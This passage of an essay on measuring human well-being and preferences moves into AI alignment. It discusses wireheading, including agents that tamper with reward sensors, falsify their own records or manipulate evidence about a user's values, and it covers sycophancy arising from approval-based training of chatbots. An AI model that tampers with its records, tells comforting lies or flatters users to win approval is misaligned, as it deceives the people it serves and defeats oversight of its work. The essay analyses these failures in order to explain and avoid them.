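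These sums are small, and most people have never had to divide $4 with a stranger. In March 2025 the researchers also surveyed people about larger decisions. One survey asked 482 people about raising the penalty for early withdrawals from a retirement account from 10% to 30%, to help people control their spending. 44% thought the penalty would leave them better off if they had chosen it themselves, compared with 19% if the government imposed it. Resentment of the government probably explains some of this difference. But people who imagine choosing a penalty may also imagine that they need one, so they may be picturing themselves with different needs in the two cases.

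### Whether the method assumes the answer

Bernheim and colleagues assume that people are "mental statists", whose basic desires are all about their own mental states. A mental statist need not be selfish in the ordinary sense, since a friend's good luck can make her glad. But the assumption implies that things she never learns about cannot make her life better or worse. Bernheim and colleagues acknowledge this, mention Nozick's experience machine as the standard objection, and reply that every definition of well-being is controversial. Their view is a form of Parfit's preference-hedonism.

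The model leaves out what the woman with the two pills wants, which is for him to live. If she chooses the cure, she will have rated the pill she refused higher on happiness and lower on grief. The model would treat her choice as random error if she were the only such person in the data, and it would imply that people prefer to be unhappy if most of them chose as she did. An official who accepted the usual weights on happiness and grief would give her the comforting belief.

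As a check, the researchers added a term for any attraction to the more equal option beyond what the ratings explained, and it was close to zero. This does not establish their assumption that people care about a partner's money only because of how it makes them feel. A participant who wants her partner to have the money for the partner's sake will probably also report being more satisfied when she shares it. Her rating would then be a sign of what she cares about, like the joy of the daughter who got into the expensive college, and the model would attribute all of her concern to her feelings. To separate concern for the partner from concern for her own feelings, someone would have to vary what the partner gets without the participant knowing, as Arrieta and Bolte did with Alex's handwritten notes.

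The experiment therefore can't show that people care only about their own mental states, because it takes this for granted. Its conclusion about Norma's problem needs less. It is enough to assume that *being the one who chooses* matters to people only through the feelings they report. One could keep the partner's money, p, in the score as a separate term,

v = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + γp,

and let the data determine γ. The estimate might be imprecise, since people's feelings about the money go along with the money itself. But the model would no longer rule out in advance that a participant cares what her partner gets.

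Weights estimated from the opt-out games alone predicted choices in the dictator games about as accurately as weights estimated from the dictator games themselves. A separate group of about 190 people rated their feelings before choosing instead of afterwards, and this made no difference, so people were probably not adjusting their ratings to justify their choices.

### Happiness against family, money and health

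A different approach is to list feelings alongside facts about a person's life and ask people to trade one against another. Benjamin, Heffetz, Kimball and Nichole Szembrot developed this approach in a 2014 study, *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction*. They asked about 4,600 Americans to choose between pairs of bundles containing different aspects of well-being. Respondents valued happiness and life satisfaction, but also aspects related to family, health, security, values and freedoms. The study described changes in each aspect only in words, such as "slightly more", and did not ask people how much of each aspect they already had.

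Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *What Do People Want?*, added both. The latest revision reports more than half a million choices by 896 people about 126 aspects of well-being. The first version reported over a million choices by 3,358 people, but its main estimates already came from the 896 who had answered questions about every aspect. Participants first rated their own lives over the past year from 0 to 100 on each aspect, then chose between changes of 1 to 8 points. For example, a woman might choose between her family's happiness rising from 58 to 62 and her freedom from anxiety rising from 40 to 47. If she finds these equally good, a point of her family's happiness is worth 1.75 times (7/4) as much to her as a point of freedom from anxiety.

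The figures below come from the first version. They show how much a one-point improvement is worth compared with the average aspect.

| Aspect or group of aspects | Value of one point |
|---|---|
| Your children's health (parents only) | 67 |
| Family health and well-being | 4.2 |
| Love and relationships | 3.6 |
| Financial security | 2.7 |
| Happiness, life satisfaction and similar measures | 1.6 to 2 |
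| Sleep | 1.0 |
| Social justice | 0.24 |
| Social trust | 0.21 |

The general conclusion is the same in the revision. Benjamin and colleagues report that participants valued family, money and health most, "not necessarily in this order". Happiness, life satisfaction and meaning were also important, but less so. By these figures, a typical parent gives her own happiness more weight than most things on the list, but far less than her children's health.

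Each question asked people to assume that everything else in their lives would stay the same. If they did, the value they gave to a child's health excludes the happiness it would bring them. Many probably couldn't, since it is hard to imagine a child falling ill while your own mood stays the same. But this can't account for much of the gap. If a point of happiness is worth at most 2, a point of the child's health would have to bring more than 33 points of happiness to be worth 67 for that reason alone. A point may not mean the same thing on both scales, and a small drop in a child's health may have made parents think of something terrible. The ranking hardly changed when the researchers compared the aspects by how widely people's ratings varied instead of by points.

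The high rank of financial security is harder to interpret. If a person's worries, meals, health care and happiness all really stay the same, financial security has little left to add. People who ranked it near the top were probably thinking of what it would bring them, including peace of mind. So its rank is weaker evidence than the rank of children's health that people care about something besides their own feelings.

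The low values for social justice and social trust don't show that people care little about strangers. When a question concerned the whole community or nation, the instructions asked people to consider only themselves and their loved ones (reproduced in the web appendix to Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, 2026). People were to imagine moving to one of two planets, both of which would exist whatever they chose, so their choice wouldn't affect anyone else living there. Someone who cares a great deal about injustice to others could therefore follow the instructions and give social justice almost no weight.

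### Looking good, and differing from other people

Parents may not want to say in a survey that they would trade their children's health for anything. To check how much this kind of reluctance affects the results, Benjamin and colleagues asked people whether someone would play down wanting each aspect of well-being because it might look bad. Having a higher income than one's neighbours scored high on this question, and children's health scored low. Aspects that people might be embarrassed to want tended to have lower estimated values, but the scores accounted for only 15% of the variation in those values. After the researchers adjusted the values for these scores, the ranking of aspects was still very similar, with a rank correlation of 0.94.

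This correction may go too far, since people might be embarrassed to want certain things because few people value them much. The revision therefore gives a range, from estimates that take answers at face value to estimates that probably overcorrect. The question also asks only about desires that people hide, so it misses a parent who exaggerates how much she cares about her children's health. But participants were not simply choosing whatever sounded noble, since some virtues that one might expect people to exaggerate ranked near the bottom of the 126 aspects, with doing one's duty 103rd and feeling generous 107th.

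People differed a lot, though less about happiness than about most things. For happiness and similar measures, someone one standard deviation above the typical person valued a point about twice as much as the typical person did, and someone one standard deviation below valued it about half as much. The higher of these two weights is roughly three to seven times the lower, depending on the measure. Benjamin and colleagues report in a set of slides that people disagreed more about aspects involving partners and children.

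We can't tell much from a person's sex, income or age about how much weight they give to their own happiness, so we have to ask them. Men and women gave almost identical answers on average, except that women cared more about not feeling anxious. Richer and poorer people did not differ systematically, and older people differed mainly in caring more about their physical health.

The weight a woman gives to her own feelings would also depend on the circumstances when we measure it. For many aspects of well-being, people who had less valued an improvement more. Benjamin and colleagues point out that the opposite can also happen, because people who love excitement seek it out and may still want more of it than others do. Where people with less do value an improvement more, no single weight is right for all circumstances. Suppose a woman's utility function is U = 12√f + m instead of U = 3f + m,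 where f is her friend's health and m is her mood. A small improvement in his health is then worth three times as much to her as an equal improvement in her mood when f is 4, but only twice as much when f is 9.

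## Building a model of a person's values

Suppose someone builds a program to help the woman with the sick friend and gives it the function U = 3f + m, where f is his health and m is her mood. Even if those weights are right, the program could use the function badly, because it can't observe f or m directly and has to estimate U from hospital records, messages and what she tells it.

*Maximise Expected Utility, not Expected Perception of Utility* (JGWeissman, 2010), a LessWrong post, describes two ways such a program could choose. It could pick the action after which it expects its own calculation of U to be highest, or it could predict the results of each action and calculate their utility now. Suppose option A would leave the program falsely believing that the world is in a state worth 10, when the real state is worth 2, and option B would bring about a state worth 8. The first program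 expects to calculate 10 after A and 8 after B, so it picks A. The second gives A a utility of 2 and B a utility of 8, so it picks B.

The first program may have every fact right when it chooses. It can predict that its later belief will be false, but it ranks options by a number it will calculate later, and the false belief raises that number. The second program follows de Blanc's distinction between the mind that calculates now and the future mind it imagines.

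AI researchers call the first program's behaviour wireheading. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate it with a chess player that gets a reward of 1 for winning and −1 for losing. A moderately capable player tries to win. A sufficiently intelligent one realises that it can alter its sensors so that they always report 1. If a is an action, s a resulting state of the world and r the reward signal, this player maximises

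Σ P(s | a) P(r | s) r,

whereas an agent with a utility function u over states of the world maximises

Σ P(s | a) u(s).

The reward signal doesn't appear in the second formula, so the second agent gains nothing by faking it. Everitt and Hutter compare the two agents to people offered Nozick's experience machine, which the first would enter and the second would not.

### Hibbard's proposal

To build the second kind of agent, a designer has to define a utility function over states of the world before the agent has learned what the world is like. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposes doing this in two steps. The agent first learns a model of its environment from its actions and observations. It then matches a specification from the designer, such as "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise", to something in the model. Since it can't be certain what state the world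 is in, it averages over the possibilities:

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) u(h, z),

where h is the history of its actions and observations, q is the model it has learned, and z is one possible history of the model's internal states.

We can picture one of Hibbard's examples as a light that is either on or off and takes a new random setting every fourth step. The agent scores 1 whenever it correctly predicts the next setting. It can watch the light or make its own sensor show whatever it chooses. If it watches, it is right on three steps out of four and guesses on the other, so it averages ¾ × 1 + ¼ × ½ = 0.875. If it controls its sensor, it loses track of the light and averages 0.5. The agent can foresee this, so it keeps watching.

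The agent has a reason to watch the light only because it is unpredictable. Hibbard notes that in a deterministic world, an agent with an accurate model would no longer need to observe anything. This is hardly a problem for a program looking after a sick man, but the specification may match nothing in the program's model, or it may match two men called John Smith. The match can also change as the program learns more. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) adds that errors in the model become errors in the utility function. If the model equates health with staying out of hospital, the program could score well by keeping the man away from his doctors, which would leave him no better off even though the program was not deceiving itself on purpose.

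Everitt and Hutter point out that an agent's sensors are part of the world, so a utility function over states of the world can still be "1 if my reward sensor shows 1". An agent with that function will tamper with the sensor. Defining utility over a model of the world therefore prevents wireheading only if the function ignores the sensors and depends on what they are supposed to measure.

Hibbard proves that the agent wouldn't replace its utility function with one that is easier to satisfy, because it would judge the change by its current function. The proof assumes that nothing in the environment can read or alter the agent's program, and he says no one can guarantee how a physical machine will behave.

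### When the feelings belong to the person

A machine's utility function should include feelings. The woman's mood is a fact about the world outside the program, just as her friend's health is. Suppose he is ill, she is feeling rather low, and the program has four options.

| What the program does | f | m | 3f + m | What its records would show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 4 | 10 | 10 |
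| Gets her friend treated | 8 | 8 | 32 | 32 |
| Tells her, falsely, that he has recovered | 2 | 9 | 15 | 15 |
| Falsifies its own records | 2 | 4 | 10 | 40 |

A program that maximises what its records will show falsifies them and helps nobody, while one that maximises 3f + m gets the friend treated. If the designer had counted only the person's mood, the program would lie to her, because her mood would be 9 after the lie and 8 after the treatment. The designer would then have given the program the wrong account of what she values. This differs from wireheading because the program has an accurate picture of the world, in which she is cheerful and her friend is still ill.

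Including her friend's health solves only part of the problem. If no treatment exists, the lie still scores higher than doing nothing, 15 to 10. If the designer thinks she would rather know the truth, the model needs a term for true beliefs worth more than the 5 points of mood that the lie would bring her. But leaving out her mood would also misrepresent her values, since she would choose the less depressing of two equally good hospitals.

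### Refusing a comforting lie

Designers rarely know a person's values in advance, so they may want the program to infer them from what she does. Suppose it starts with two equally probable hypotheses, that she wants her friend to be well and that she only wants to believe he is well. She drives him to appointments, pays for his medicine and rings the ward every evening. This behaviour is equally likely on both hypotheses, because getting him well is ordinarily the best way to become confident that he is well. Under Bayes' rule, the program multiplies the odds by the ratio of the probabilities of her behaviour on the two hypotheses. That ratio is 1, so the odds stay even, and would stay even after a hundred more days of the same behaviour.

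Then a relative offers to tell her that he is recovering, whatever the doctors say, and she refuses. Suppose a refusal has a probability of 0.9 if she wants him well and 0.1 if she only wants to believe it. The probability that she wants him well rises to

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9.

If she had accepted, it would have fallen to 0.1.

The result depends heavily on the 0.9 and the 0.1. If she expects to see through the story, she might refuse it even if she only wants peace of mind. If that makes the second probability 0.6 instead of 0.1, her refusal raises the first hypothesis only to 0.6. She might also simply hate being lied to about anything. The choice between the two pills would help here, because both leave her with a false belief about whether he is alive, so a dislike of false beliefs gives her no reason to choose the cure. (Nobody has to deceive her to find out.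 The program can ask what she would want, or notice whether she asks the doctors for the truth.)

A designer can also rule out the right answer from the start by assuming that every utility function must be perception-determined. This assumption gives the first hypothesis a probability of 0, and no number of refusals can raise it.

Many AI researchers get figures like 0.9 from a formula called Boltzmann rationality, which *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes and criticises. It is the rule Bernheim and colleagues used to predict choices from scores, with expected utility multiplied by a factor β that measures how reliably the person picks the better option. With β = 1, she refuses 90% of the time if her own utility function scores refusing about 2.2 points higher. With β = −1, she tends to pick whatever she likes least, and her refusal becomes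 evidence that she wanted the lie. Tan and colleagues cite a result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that even a preference for simpler models can't rule out such perverse readings. Choices alone were not enough to settle Norma's values either. The program must also make the safe assumption that people are usually trying to get what they want.

### When the program can influence the evidence

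If the program words the offer neutrally, it can expect her answer, on average, to favour neither hypothesis. It assigns equal chances to a refusal, which would move the probability to 0.9, and an acceptance, which would move it to 0.1, so the average is 0.5. But if it can word the offer so that she is certain to accept, and then treats her acceptance as if the offer had been neutral, it will conclude that she only wants to believe her friend is well, which is much easier to satisfy.

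Everitt and Hutter give a chess version of this. A program assigns a 2/3 probability to losing being worth −1, its true value, and a 1/3 probability to losing being worth +1. A neutral position is worth 0 either way. The program learns which value is right from its reward signal, which it can tamper with. It chooses to lose on purpose and set the signal to 1, because the evidence will then seem to prove that losing is good, which gives this plan an expected utility of 1.

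Their remedy is to allow only actions that leave the program's expected belief about the utility function unchanged. Losing is then worth ⅔ × (−1) + ⅓ × 1 = −⅓, so the program prefers the neutral position. They prove that a program under this rule has no incentive to tamper with its evidence, but they consider only a single choice and leave open how to set the starting probabilities.

The proof also assumes that the true utility function is fixed, whatever the program does, but real people can change. If the program spends a year teaching the woman to want only reassurance, its belief that she wants reassurance will be correct. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues more generally that if an AI system's only aim is to satisfy the preferences people express, that aim doesn't distinguish between respecting people and changing what they want.

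### Training on approval

Chatbots based on large language models already learn partly from people's approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method, raters compare pairs of answers, and developers train the model to produce answers like the ones the raters preferred. Tan and colleagues place this within what they call the preferentist approach, which assumes that people roughly maximise a utility function and that rational agents should maximise expected utility. It also assumes that an AI system should satisfy the preferences of the person it serves, or the combined preferences if it serves many people.

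Tan and colleagues challenge all of this, partly because people adapt to what is available, so someone in an oppressive or addictive environment may come to want what it offers. Appealing to her informed preferences doesn't help if she already knows the facts. They propose that a general assistant follow the ideal of a good assistant, who puts a person's values ahead of her passing requests and leaves hard choices to her. They add that the people who compare answers for developers are mostly judging whether an answer is helpful or truthful, not saying what they want for themselves.

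Users' own reactions are a different kind of data. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believes this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users who tried it liked it. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. Its earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That would be an improvement, although people can be satisfied for a long time with something that is bad for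 them.

A thumbs-up is a poor record of a user's preferences, because she usually clicks it right after reading the answer, before she knows its consequences. Someone who approves of a flattering answer might still prefer an adviser who doesn't flatter her. So some of the problems that people blame on using preferences in AI training come from not finding out what people prefer.

Several studies show how much a user's approval of an AI's responses can differ from what is good for her. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), users clearly preferred AI models that validated them unconditionally, even though such models made them less inclined to act considerately towards others. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for ones that could distort a user's beliefs or values,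 or lead her to act against those values, for instance by sending romantic messages that Claude had scripted word for word. Severe cases were rare, and even the most common type occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm got more thumbs-up than average.

Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that this might reflect a lasting wish to defer to the AI, and not just short-term approval. We can't tell which from the approval ratings. Some users later regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted, and one wrote "it wasn't me". Such regret is better evidence of a mistake because it is the user's own judgement after seeing the result.

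In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to versions of a model that sought relationships with users to varying degrees, and had them talk to it every weekday for four weeks. At first, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth conversation, the gap had narrowed to 4 points. People also grew sadder about conversations ending, especially with the relationship-seeking versions. A month of use did not discernibly improve their psychological or social health.

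This is a little like the case of Parfit's addict, who satisfies a powerful desire every morning and gets nothing from it. But the people in this study still found the friendlier versions somewhat more engaging after a month, and a lack of benefit is not harm. The result is more direct evidence against relying on early ratings, which Kirk and colleagues conclude overstate how much people will approve of such behaviour in the long run.

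However, replacing approval as a training target might not remove the flattery. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy at each stage of training in three open models, using three tests. Before preference training, when the models had learned only from general text and example answers, their scores were already at least 92% of what they were afterwards. Preference training raised the score in only 4 of the 9 comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. These are small models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and OpenAI's account suggests that user clicks can do more damage than these results show. Approval may also affect the earlier stages indirectly, since developers sometimes use answers written by existing models as examples. Still, the study is good evidence that preference training doesn't cause most of the problem.

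### Serving what people want or what is good for them

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI companies should offer at least one mode trained and tested for users' long-term well-being. They describe a user who keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. She would rate a comforting answer highest each time, but after weeks of such answers she may have put off looking honestly at her situation. They suggest asking willing users days or weeks later about regret, clarity and progress towards their goals, and training on whichever of these measures prove reliable.

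They respond to the objection that such a mode would be paternalistic by saying that users should choose it, be able to overrule it and get a brief reason whenever it disagrees with them. They accept that some paternalism would remain, since a company can steer people by how it labels and presents the options. They would keep ordinary preference training for tasks like coding, where a user can quickly see whether the answer is good.

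Developers have moved in this direction too. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, discusses AI for human flourishing. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses in training, sets out the company's own position. It says Claude should attend to a user's immediate desires, her deeper goals, her right to make decisions about her own life, and her long-term flourishing. It also says Claude should not encourage more engagement or reliance than is in her genuine interest. Reliance is acceptable under the constitution if she would endorse it on reflection, as when someone wants working code and doesn't want to learn to write it.

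The constitution therefore combines the two targets. Its test for reliance is a form of informed preference, but "genuine interest" and "flourishing" are terms of welfare. To apply these terms without imposing one idea of the good life, Askell and colleagues tell Claude to draw on humanity's accumulated wisdom, including that flattery and manipulation are corrosive and that moralising is disrespectful. Hausman similarly uses platitudes to judge when people choose well for themselves. Both approaches help least when the platitudes conflict, for example when leaving someone to make her own decision means watching her grow more isolated. Askell and colleagues also acknowledge that Claude's behaviour may not always live up to the constitution's aims.

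The case for following preferences rests partly on respect. An adult is entitled to run her own life without justifying her priorities to a machine or the company that sells it. She also usually knows more about her circumstances than they do. Targeting welfare instead would require the company to decide what makes a life go well and apply its answer to millions of people who disagree about it. A company that measures welfare by mood or life satisfaction will treat sacrifices for a child, a cause or a sick parent as mistakes to correct.

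The case for welfare is that people make mistakes they would want pointed out. Ruth took a job because she wrongly expected to enjoy it, and an assistant that had helped her write the application without mentioning the hours would have served her badly. The case is stronger when the assistant can shape what she wants, because a company could then use it to change her preferences into ones that are easier to satisfy.

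Informed preferences already allow for most mistakes like Ruth's, so those mistakes give us no reason to abandon preferences. Evidence about welfare can help us spot choices that may rest on a bad forecast, but using it to overrule someone whose forecast is accurate is harder to justify. The difficult cases are those in which a person knows the facts but her wants have changed for the worse, perhaps because of the assistant. We can't tell from her current preferences whether the change was good, so a designer has to rely on a view of what is good for her or on what she wanted before.

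Suppose the woman who is thinking of nursing her father asks an assistant for advice. An assistant trained only on approval may tell her whatever she seems to want to hear, while one trained to maximise her later happiness may press her to keep her job. Askell and colleagues say that when a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can voice its concerns but should still try to fix it the way the user wants. By the same rule, the assistant should tell the woman that she will probably be less happy at home and, if she still wants to go, help her find a tenant for her flat.
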